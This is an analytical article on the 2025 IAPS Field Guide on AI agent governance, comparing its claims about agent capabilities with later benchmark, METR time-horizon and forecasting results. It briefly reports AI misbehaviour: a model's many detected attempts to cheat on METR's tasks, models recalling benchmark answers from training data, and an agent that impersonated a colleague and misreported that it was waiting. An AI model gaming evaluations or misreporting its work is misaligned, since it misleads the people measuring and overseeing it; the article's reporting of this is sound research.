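# AI agent capabilities in the 2025 Field Guide co-authored by Rida Fayyaz, and how its expectations have fared

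## What the Field Guide is and what it said agents could do

*AI Agent Governance: A Field Guide* is a report on AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks for people, such as repairing software or buying something online, while an ordinary chatbot only gives advice. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published it in April 2025. Its three authors, Jam Kraprayoon, Zoe Williams and Rida Fayyaz, posted it to the preprint server arXiv in May. They wrote mainly about governance, meaning how companies and governments should manage the risks from agents. The urgency of that work depends on what agents can do and how fast they are improving, and the authors gave their view of both before discussing the risks.

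IAPS presents the Guide as an "accessible guide" to a young field, and in their conclusion the authors address researchers, policymakers and technologists. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations' telecommunications agency, ITU, cites the Guide, dates it 17 April and names only Kraprayoon as author. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists it as reputable guidance for organisations that run agents, alongside documents from Singapore's IMDA and the Australian Signals Directorate.

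According to her IAPS profile, Rida Fayyaz has a background in engineering, spent seven years in technical project management at Tesla and Apple, and holds a Master's in Public Policy from the University of California, Berkeley. Her thesis there, written with the non-profit The Future Society, was a roadmap for engaging with US federal policymaking on the regulation of large language models. The Guide does not attribute sections to any one of its three authors, so its judgements about agents are joint.

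### What counts as an agent

The Field Guide defines agents as AI systems that "can autonomously achieve goals in the world" with little or no explicit human instruction about how. It treats agency as a matter of degree. A system is more agentic if it can pursue complex, long-term and loosely specified goals in open-ended settings, if it acts on its surroundings without a person in between, and if it adapts to circumstances it wasn't prepared for. An image classifier has little agency. OpenAI's Operator, a system previewed in January 2025 that uses a web browser by itself, has more.

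Suppose someone asks an agent to buy a certain book for under $20, to arrive by Friday. The agent is built around a foundation model, a large general-purpose model like those behind ChatGPT and Claude. By itself, the model only produces output such as text. The software around it, which developers call scaffolding, sends it the request and a list of available tools, carries out the action specified in its reply, and sends back the result. This process repeats until the model's output marks the job as done.

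Within the loop, the model has to plan by splitting the errand into smaller goals: find the right edition, compare sellers, check delivery dates and pay. If the cheapest seller cannot deliver before Monday, the model has to revise the plan. Its short-term memory is the text that fits into its context window, the limited amount it can process at once. This includes the request and the pages visited so far. Long-term memory is typically an outside database, where the scaffolding might look up the buyer's address from an earlier order. The tools are the browser and the payment form. The Field Guide also lists collaboration with other agents as a component. A job this small hardly needs it, but the agent could have a second agent compare prices.

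### The verdict, and the failures behind it

Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz judged the agents of early 2025 useful for short tasks and little more. Agents could sometimes match people on software tasks that take a person 30 minutes to an hour, at a fraction of the cost. They did considerably worse than people on longer tasks across a range of benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing systems. They could also fail at tasks that take a person 15 minutes or less. Salesforce's commercial agents needed detailed instructions, including the order of steps. The Guide said that agents therefore fell "far short of the promise of being a skilled virtual worker".

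The Field Guide bases this verdict mainly on agents' unreliability, which it attributes partly to hallucination, a model's tendency to produce plausible but false statements. A chatbot that hallucinates gives a wrong answer, but an agent can go on to base a series of actions on the error.

Agents were also weak at planning. In one machine-learning research task that restricted the choice of model design, they tried a lightly modified transformer, the standard design, 84% of the time, although it suited the task badly. After a failure, they had trouble reconsidering their approach and fell into repetitive loops. A small surprise, such as an "unauthorized" error on a web page, could leave them stuck. Some agents accidentally shut down the process they were running in. Agents also often misread the buttons and windows on a screen, and the open web was harder for them than a controlled test environment.

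Part of this list was already becoming outdated when IAPS published it. Researchers at METR, an independent non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, had read about thirty failed runs from an older GPT-4 model and about thirty from a newer model. They reported in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which the Guide cites, that the newer model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had failed. It still struggled when feedback was unclear or when it had to seek out information.

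Later work suggests the same. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which places agents in a survival game, most agents eventually recovered from explicit errors, though often after long trial and error. They did worse at multi-stage preparation and at remembering details when no error message prompted them. Agents that operate a computer screen now seem to make more errors in deciding what to do than in carrying out actions such as clicks. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) classes most failures in its collection as wrong decisions, while it gives estimates for two other datasets in which 71% and 84% of errors were in the execution of single actions. Different teams built these datasets, so the contrast is only weak evidence of a trend. The more useful finding is that the median error came to light 17 steps after its root cause.

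Agents also still get stuck in loops. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner for a file location over a company's chat system. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. In 72% of the 95 failed runs studied, the record contained evidence of the error before the run failed, and in most of those cases no agent acted on it. These labels came from an AI model. The sample includes only failures, so it can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, but it does suggest that many failures come from not using information already available.

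### Why errors compound

The Field Guide said that long tasks are harder because each step of a plan can fail, so longer plans are less likely to succeed. It gave no numbers. As an illustration, if an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, it has about a 37% chance of completing a 100-step plan in which every step must go right. The chance of success drops below one half at step 69, as Wang and colleagues note. At 99.9% per step, the same 100-step plan would succeed about 90% of the time, so small gains in reliability matter a great deal.

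The calculation assumes that no error can be repaired. Wang and colleagues also model recovery, using invented but plausible rates. At each step, a run without errors has a 3% chance of making one, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. With no recovery, about one run in ten survives 100 steps. If the agent has a 25% chance per step of repairing the error, about six in ten survive. So an agent that notices and repairs its mistakes can get much further than its error rate alone suggests.

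Measurements partly support this. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of linked tasks that an agent carries out by sending requests to simulated web services, such as renewing an expired login or correcting a rejected request. Multiplying the success rates for the separate tasks predicted that 41% of 20-task chains would succeed, but 74% did. Some of the gap arises because the grading did not recheck every intermediate step, and some because a model that handles the early parts of a chain tends to handle the later ones too.

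Correlation can also hurt performance. In one older coding system that Wang and colleagues cite, edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, suggests that poor recovery makes long runs fail faster than they would at a constant risk of failure.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord had proposed that agents have a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need for the task, like the fixed chance that a radioactive atom decays. Ord dropped the idea in 2026, concluding that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. According to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), success rates across many different tasks cannot show whether the risk falls during a task, and repeated runs of the same task are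 better evidence. When a test mixes hard tasks with easy ones, the hard ones account for most of the early failures, so the risk appears to fall even if it stays constant within every task.

Engineers can also design around the problem. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that split a very long task into the smallest possible steps to contain errors before they spread. Much of the work people would like to give agents doesn't divide cleanly enough for this approach.

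### Four routes to better agents

Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz named four ways agents might improve: stronger models, better scaffolding, teams of agents, and better infrastructure. Of these, stronger models have probably improved agents the most since then.

The Guide covers both larger models and test-time compute, the extra processing that lets a model reason for longer before it answers. OpenAI's o1 and o3 and DeepSeek's R1 were the new examples at the time. The Guide said longer reasoning could make agents more likely to backtrack and less likely to hallucinate, and cited a factual quiz on which o1-preview hallucinated about 44% of the time, against 61% for the earlier GPT-4o. A quiz is weak evidence about agents, but the general expectation held up. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a 2026 survey, reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49.0% on a coding test and the later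 Claude Opus 4 scored 73.2% with the same scaffold.

The evidence on scaffolding is less clear. The Field Guide cited the research group Palisade, which reached 95% on a hacking test by improving an agent's prompts and tools. Scaffolds can still change scores: *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports 45.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in a standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. But in METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor OpenAI's Codex did significantly better than METR's default general-purpose scaffolds. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) compares three models in three scaffolds and finds that the scaffold explains 0.3% of the variation in results and the model 2.7%, while the task accounts for most of the explained variation. The scaffold did affect cost, which for one model was twice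 as high in the most expensive scaffold as in the cheapest.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues weigh models and scaffolds differently. In their data on 18 models, scaffolds explain more of the variation in performance for a given price than models do, and changing the scaffold can make the same accuracy up to 100 times cheaper. However, their usual baseline is a single general-purpose scaffold, and they have too little data over time to say whether scaffolds have improved. Their result shows how much a badly matched scaffold can waste, but does not establish that scaffolding drove the progress after April 2025.

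For teams of agents, the Field Guide relied on research that found specialised teams more accurate and faster, and on experiments in which agents debated one another to reduce hallucinations. However, *PACE* (2026) pools earlier studies and finds that teams do slightly worse on average than single agents with similar computing resources, with exceptions such as tasks that split into parallel parts. In more recent experiments, reported in *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams outperformed single agents but cost substantially more to run.

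Team size also affects performance. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) reports that the best of ten ten-agent teams beat the best of 100 separate agents on 10 of 12 tasks, while a single team of 100 did worse than the ten small teams on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. OpenAI used a much larger group of agents for the solution it announced in 2026 to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. According to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize*, around 10,000 agents worked largely autonomously for 88 hours. This one result doesn't show how much teamwork contributed beyond the large amount of computing power.

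Infrastructure, meaning memory systems, tool libraries and sealed-off environments for running agents safely, has grown much as the Field Guide expected. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes the kits for building agents that OpenAI released in March 2025 and Anthropic in September 2025. Anthropic's kit uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to outside tools. It is hard to tell how much this has added to what agents can do, since a new tool helps only if the model can use it well.

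The Field Guide commits to very little on timing. It says that how agents will develop, and over what timeline, is "still far from obvious", and that views differ on whether any of the four routes will lead to highly autonomous systems. Its conclusion is a little bolder, saying that the first wave of capable agents "may be just months or years" from the mass market. It cites other people's figures, including a seven-month doubling in the length of task that agents can complete and a prediction of one billion agents in service, but sets no date of its own. The borrowed figures are easier to check than "months or years", since it is hard to think of anything that could have happened by the end of 2026 to prove that phrase wrong.

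## The benchmark scores the Guide used, and where those tests stand now

The Field Guide relies largely on benchmark scores in judging that agents do poorly on longer tasks. Its appendix lists results for eleven tests, and a table in the summary includes six of them. GAIA consists of questions people might bring to an assistant, and answering them requires browsing the web, reading several types of file and reasoning through several steps. WebArena has agents find information and complete tasks on a set of websites. Cybench consists of "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text. In TAU-bench, an agent serves a simulated customer while following a company's rules.

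SWE-bench Verified matters most here because its later history is the best documented. An agent receives the code of a real software project and a description of a problem reported on the code-sharing site GitHub, and must change the code to fix it. Automated tests that the agent can't see then check whether it succeeded. Claude Opus 5 ranks first with 97.0% on the testing company Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard, last updated on 1 September 2026.

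| Test | Agents, in the Guide | People, in the Guide | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 15% | 92% | none cited |
| WebArena | 14.41% | 78.24% | none cited |
| Cybench | struggled with puzzles that take human teams over 11 minutes | no percentage | none cited |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20.8%, falling to 4.8% for repairs that take a person 1–4 hours and 0% for longer ones | no percentage | 97.0% overall (September 2026) |
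| TAU-bench | under 50% | no percentage | 81.2% (February 2025) |

The Guide gives Claude 3.7 Sonnet's TAU-bench score of 81.2% in a footnote added after its table was compiled.

### RE-Bench and the effect of time

The Guide's most informative comparison between agents and people came from RE-Bench, a set of seven open-ended problems in machine-learning research. On these problems, 61 experts made 71 eight-hour attempts. When agents and experts both had two hours per problem, the agents scored four times as high. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent.

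The Guide's summary describes the first of these results as agents outperforming people "in 2-hour tasks", which is misleading because only the time allowed changed, not the problems. Agents made quick early progress and then gained little from extra time, while the experts kept improving. Gaining little from extra time is a different weakness from being unable to do a long task at all.

An eight-hour agent run used about $123 of computing, while eight hours of an expert's work cost $1,855, enough to pay for fifteen agent runs. It is less clear how much those runs would have been worth, because agents of that period gained little from extra time.

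### How old the figures were

The summary table is labelled "as of December 2024". Kraprayoon, Williams and Fayyaz did compile the results that month (the appendix gives the date as December 2025, an obvious slip in a report published in April of that year), but some of the results were much older. The figures for GAIA (15%) and WebArena (14.41%) are GPT-4's scores from the papers that introduced the two tests, in November and July 2023. The summary presents them as the best that agents had achieved, but they are weak evidence of how far agents trailed people at the end of 2024. Other rows use the newer GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the table mixes agents of different generations under one date.

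The same may be true of other rows in the appendix that show agents far behind people. One is OSWorld, a test of operating a computer, where the scores are 12.24% for agents and about 72% for people. The OSWorld paper dates from April 2024, before much of the work on agents that control a screen.

The Guide's longer table understated the best agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by almost 20 points. It gives 33.2% for an agent built on GPT-4o and 53% for one built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The Guide's text also reports 71.7% for an agent based on OpenAI's o3, and a footnote gives 70.3% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with custom scaffolding. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) cites a public result from 2024 of 62.2% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nine points above the table's figure for that model.

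The Guide's text also makes a mistake in the other direction, by overstating o3's lead. It says o3 far outperformed the next best agent, which it puts at 48.9%, but the Guide's own table lists another agent at 53%. o3's lead over the 62.2% result was under ten points instead of nearly 23.

The Guide's success rates by repair time describe a weaker agent than the 53% overall score in the same row. By Vals AI's count, 194 of the 500 tasks take a person under 15 minutes, 261 take up to an hour, 42 take one to four hours and only three take longer. If the 20.8% refers to the 261 tasks, an agent with the Guide's success rates would have solved about 56 of the 306 tasks above 15 minutes. To reach 53% overall, it would also have needed to solve 209 of the tasks under 15 minutes, but there are only 194. If the 20.8% covers everything under an hour, the mismatch is even larger. The 0% for the longest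 repairs is based on only three tasks.

### The drop on longer repairs has almost gone

Vals AI's results show how that breakdown has since changed. Its tests use a deliberately simple scaffold that gives the model only a command line. Gemini 2.5 Pro dates from around the time of the Guide, and Claude Opus 4.5 from late 2025.

| Human repair time | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 5 |
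|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 194 | 73% | 88% | 98% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 261 | 48% | 75% | 97% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 42 | 14% | 40% | 90% |
| Over 4 hours | 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| All tasks | 500 | 54.4% | 76.4% | 97.0% |

The Guide was right in the spring of 2025 that agents did much worse on longer repairs. This was still true at the end of the year, when Claude Opus 4.5 solved most of the short tasks but well under half of those lasting one to four hours. By September 2026 the gap had nearly disappeared, and DeepSeek V4 Pro solved all 42 of the one-to-four-hour tasks. The group of longest tasks is too small to support any conclusion.

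Running SWE-bench has also become cheaper. The Guide cited an estimate of about $6,000 for one run, without saying which version of the benchmark. At Vals AI's prices, running all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks costs about $645 with Claude Opus 5 and about $20 with GPT-5.6 Luna, which scored 93.0%.

Vals AI has now retired SWE-bench Verified because it is saturated, meaning that top scores are too close to the maximum to separate one model from another. The Guide had discussed saturation as something that mostly happened to question-and-answer tests, such as GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions on which OpenAI's o1 beat human experts less than a year after the test came out. It described progress on agent benchmarks as "more mixed". SWE-bench Verified, an agent benchmark, became saturated about two years after its release in August 2024.

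### The forecast for the end of 2026

The Guide's only dated forecast of benchmark scores, taken from Pimpale and colleagues, was that agents would reach at least 90% on SWE-bench, Cybench and RE-Bench by the end of 2026, and that they were more likely to get there late than early.

The method behind the forecast has two steps. Pimpale and colleagues first fitted a straight line between a model's release date and its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers:

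rating = c × date + d

They then fitted an S-shaped curve between rating and benchmark score:

score = σ(e × rating + f)

Here σ is a function that rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it nears its ceiling, which was 100% for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. To choose among six such methods, the researchers withheld the later scores of 38 existing models and predicted them from the earlier scores. This method came second, with a typical error of 9.5 percentage points for the leading models. They chose it over the top-ranked method because ratings were available for nearly all of the leading models.

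They also made separate forecasts for simple agents, which all used the same plain scaffold, and for the best public agents, which their developers had tuned for the test. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in the plain scaffold, while the best public agent scored 62.2%.

| Target | Best public agents | Simple agents |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on SWE-bench Verified | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) | January 2028 |
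| 90% on Cybench | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) | June 2027 |
| Score of 1 on RE-Bench | no forecast | December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates in brackets are 95% intervals. The Guide's summary gets the general direction right, since each interval extends further after the central date than before it. But the RE-Bench target was a score of 1, the level of the human experts, not 90% as the Guide says. The Guide also omits that the first two dates apply only to highly tuned agents. It exaggerates the possible delays, giving two to three years for SWE-bench and Cybench and up to eight for RE-Bench. The SWE-bench interval ends only 18 months after the central date. The RE-Bench interval ends about six and a half years after December 2026, and eight years is roughly the width of the whole interval.

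The forecast for January 2026 was that the best public agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) puts the best score at 80.9% that February, so progress had been a little slower than predicted. By 1 September, ten models were above 90% on Vals AI's leaderboard. The best score therefore passed 90% at most about five months after the forecast's central date, well within its interval and before the Guide's deadline.

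The forecast for simple agents was much too low. It was 54% for January 2026, but Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored 76.4% in Vals AI's minimal scaffold. Simple agents then passed 90% at least 16 months before the predicted date. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecast might be too low, because their data came mostly from models older than the new reasoning models, which use test-time compute. They expected simple agents to trail tuned ones by 33 points at the start of 2026, but the actual gap was about five. That fits later evidence that the choice of scaffold now matters less than the choice of model on coding tests.

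Success on SWE-bench doesn't settle the other two forecasts. Cybench has had far fewer public attempts at tuning, which Pimpale and colleagues thought was why their two forecasts for it were so close, at 55% and 66% for January 2026. RE-Bench is even harder to predict, as its wide interval shows. The central dates for both benchmarks fall in December 2026, so the forecasters saw roughly even odds that agents would miss each target this year. The Guide said that agents "will achieve" all three targets, which was a more confident claim than the research behind it supported.

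### What a high score is worth

The Field Guide warned that benchmarks could make agents look better than they are. A test needs a clear problem and a solution that a computer can check, and real work often has neither. The RE-Bench paper had pointed out that AI research involves unclear goals, poor instructions and slow feedback.

SWE-bench Verified turned out to have further problems. OpenAI created this version of the test in 2024, with software engineers reviewing each task, but stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Its staff had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. The tests for one task required a function named get_annotation, so a correct repair that used any other name would fail.

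Flaws like these make agents look less capable than they are, but the second problem inflates their scores. The tasks come from public code, and some of the solutions were in the models' training data. OpenAI used GPT-5 to test three models for knowledge of the tasks, and all three could reproduce parts of the original fixes or descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash produced details of one task when given only its ID number. In another task, the hidden tests required a setting that the problem description left out, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

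Together, the two problems make the latest scores look odd. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, 16% of the whole test, which OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible to solve as written. Claude Opus 5 failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82. Either the audit was too harsh, or the model was good at guessing what the tests checked for, or it had seen the answers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that only 5–10% of the tasks are faulty, but still labels the test "Flawed". The scores alone can't show how much of the rise since 2025 comes from memorised solutions, but it probably isn't all of it, because the repairs were already public when Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.4%.

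Even a legitimate pass may not meet a software project's needs. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of projects used in the test reviewed code changes that had passed its automated grading, and they would have rejected many of the changes. The reviewers covered only three of the test's twelve projects, but these account for 95 of its 500 tasks. The tasks are also small. In METR's sample, the original human fix changed about 17 lines of code on average.

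OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but five months later reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) that about 30% of the new test's tasks were broken.

Epoch AI instead tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch judged the results by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% of the available marks.

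Hong (2026) reported on six models, including newer versions of those two, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

This is one small organisation grading its own kind of work, and partial marks don't show what share of jobs were completed. Still, it is good evidence for the Guide's warning, because some models of the same generation had solved nearly all of SWE-bench Verified. Hong and colleagues think the gap exists partly because benchmark designers usually want to measure progress over earlier models, and a test can do that without resembling anyone's job.

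## METR's measurements of how long a task agents can complete

The Field Guide bases its view that agents could sometimes match people on software tasks of 30 minutes to an hour on two results from METR. In the older one, an evaluation from August 2024, METR found that agents did about as well as people on tasks that take a person roughly 30 minutes, but succeeded less than 20% of the time on tasks of more than an hour. On tasks that both did well, an agent cost about one-thirtieth as much as a person. That ratio leaves out the tasks agents were bad at, so an employer could not have expected to save as much on an ordinary mix of work.

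In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the length of task the best agents can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. This is an earlier version of the METR paper that compared failed runs of older and newer models. The Guide repeats the seven-month figure, while the IAPS web page gives only "every few months".

### How METR calculates a time horizon

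Kwa and colleagues measure an agent's 50% time horizon, which is how long humans take to complete the tasks at which the agent succeeds half the time.

METR calculated it using 170 tasks with known human completion times: 66 single steps that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds, 97 longer tasks in areas such as programming and cybersecurity, and the seven RE-Bench problems. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes three seconds. Fixing the input files for a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program that tests financial trades takes eight hours.

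Skilled professionals with about five years of experience on average made over 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. For most tasks, METR takes an average of the successful attempts as the task's length. Kwa and colleagues then ran agents built on 13 models on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. σ is the same S-shaped function as in the SWE-bench forecast. It equals one half when its input is zero, which happens when t equals h, so the horizon is the task length at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from 5 to 10 minutes changes σ's input as much as going from 5 to 10 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025,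 had a horizon of about 50 minutes.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that equal multiples of human time are equal steps in difficulty. He found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means some of the progress before the Guide was easier than METR's chart suggests, but the same isn't true of progress since then, which started from a horizon of about 50 minutes.

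### What a horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take a person, not how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of measurements. An agent's chance of success also varies from task to task, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always solved about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

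An eight-hour horizon also doesn't mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job, because METR times skilled people who are new to the task. When Kwa and colleagues tested a few tasks from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, eight hours of a newcomer's work could take an experienced employee about 30 to 90 minutes.

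Like other benchmarks, METR's tasks are tidier than most work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the surroundings change during the task. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but they were improving about as fast on both. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary published with the paper, noted that agents couldn't reliably do even fairly low-skilled computer work, such as the work of a remote assistant.

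### What reliability costs

METR also reports 80% horizons, because few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. Kwa and colleagues found these to be about a fifth as long as the 50% horizons. In *tdko's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, tdo (2025) noted that METR's figures for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%.

A fivefold gap corresponds to a β of about 0.6 in the formula above. An agent with a 50-minute horizon would then fail about a quarter of 15-minute tasks, which fits the Guide's remark that agents could fail even at tasks this short. Extrapolating from the curve gives 99% reliability only on tasks of about 15 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could distort the result.

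The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the choice between them affects estimates of how long a task agents can complete much more than estimates of how fast they are improving.

### The seven-month trend was too slow

If the horizon doubles every seven months, it grows by a factor of 2^(12/7), or about 3.3, in a year. A horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025 would then reach about 2.7 hours in February 2026.

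METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Even the bottom of the interval is nearly twice the projection, and the central estimate implies a doubling time of about three months.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, does not take the 12-hour figure literally, because the test has few very long tasks and the times humans would need for many of them are guesses. Still, Cotra's post counts 19 software tasks estimated to take humans more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

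A change in METR's tasks complicates the comparison. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon rose only from 56 minutes to 60, and starting from 60 minutes would raise the projection to just 3.3 hours. Some other models' estimates changed more, with GPT-5's rising by 55% and those for two versions of GPT-4 falling by 35% and 57%. Lower figures for old models and higher ones for new models make the trend steeper.

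| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the revision, because METR kept its old estimates for the earliest models. The other rows show faster growth on the revised tasks, but even on the original tasks, growth since 2024 was already much faster than the average of one doubling every seven months.

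Kwa and colleagues had said in March 2025 that progress might have sped up in 2024. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a LessWrong post, METR put the faster pace at one doubling every three to five months, based on only six data points. That pace would have given a horizon of between 4.4 and 13.3 hours in February 2026, a range that includes METR's estimate. The paper the Guide cited therefore also contained a better basis for predicting the following year, though relying on it in April 2025 would have been risky.

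### Agents outgrow the test

On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. METR estimates the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time, which requires enough tasks that the agent fails, and by then few such tasks were left. Human completion times are also least reliable for the longest tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more had measured human times.

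METR detected more attempts to cheat by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold, and the model's result depended on how METR scored those attempts.

| How METR scores cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

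METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, based partly on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Because METR used the trend to interpret Sol's result, that result is not independent evidence for the trend.

### Longer tasks and tasks that need judgement

On 20 November 2026, METR published results from a new set of tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly...* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

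*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. The Guide's trend of doubling every seven months would have reached only 6 hours 40 minutes by November 2026, about a sixth of a 40-hour week. In January, Cotra forecast 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. Most of the human times in the new task set are estimates, so "a week" is a rough figure.

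A doubling time of 3.6 months means tenfold growth in a year. It falls between the January figures for models since 2023 and models since 2024, so by itself it does not show whether progress is speeding up or slowing down. The LessWrong post on tenfold growth predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but there is no clear sign of a slowdown yet.

Agents did worse where the work needed judgement. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article. Yet METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, where models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both can be true if a design can pass the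 bar without being useful to METR. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. There are few such tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

METR has also looked for faster progress at Anthropic. Its main result, as reported by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check most of the reasoning.

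### Whether the trend carries over to real work

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong reanalysis of METR's data, allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including failed attempts and tasks that no person had completed. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons themselves were less stable. Taking failed human attempts into account raised them by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

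None of this tests whether METR's tasks resemble real work. The author and investor Ramez Naam thinks they don't. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from inside OpenAI and Google to compare how often agents succeed on tasks there with what METR's trend would predict for the same models. According to Faisal, the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and an adjusted 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam's METR-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

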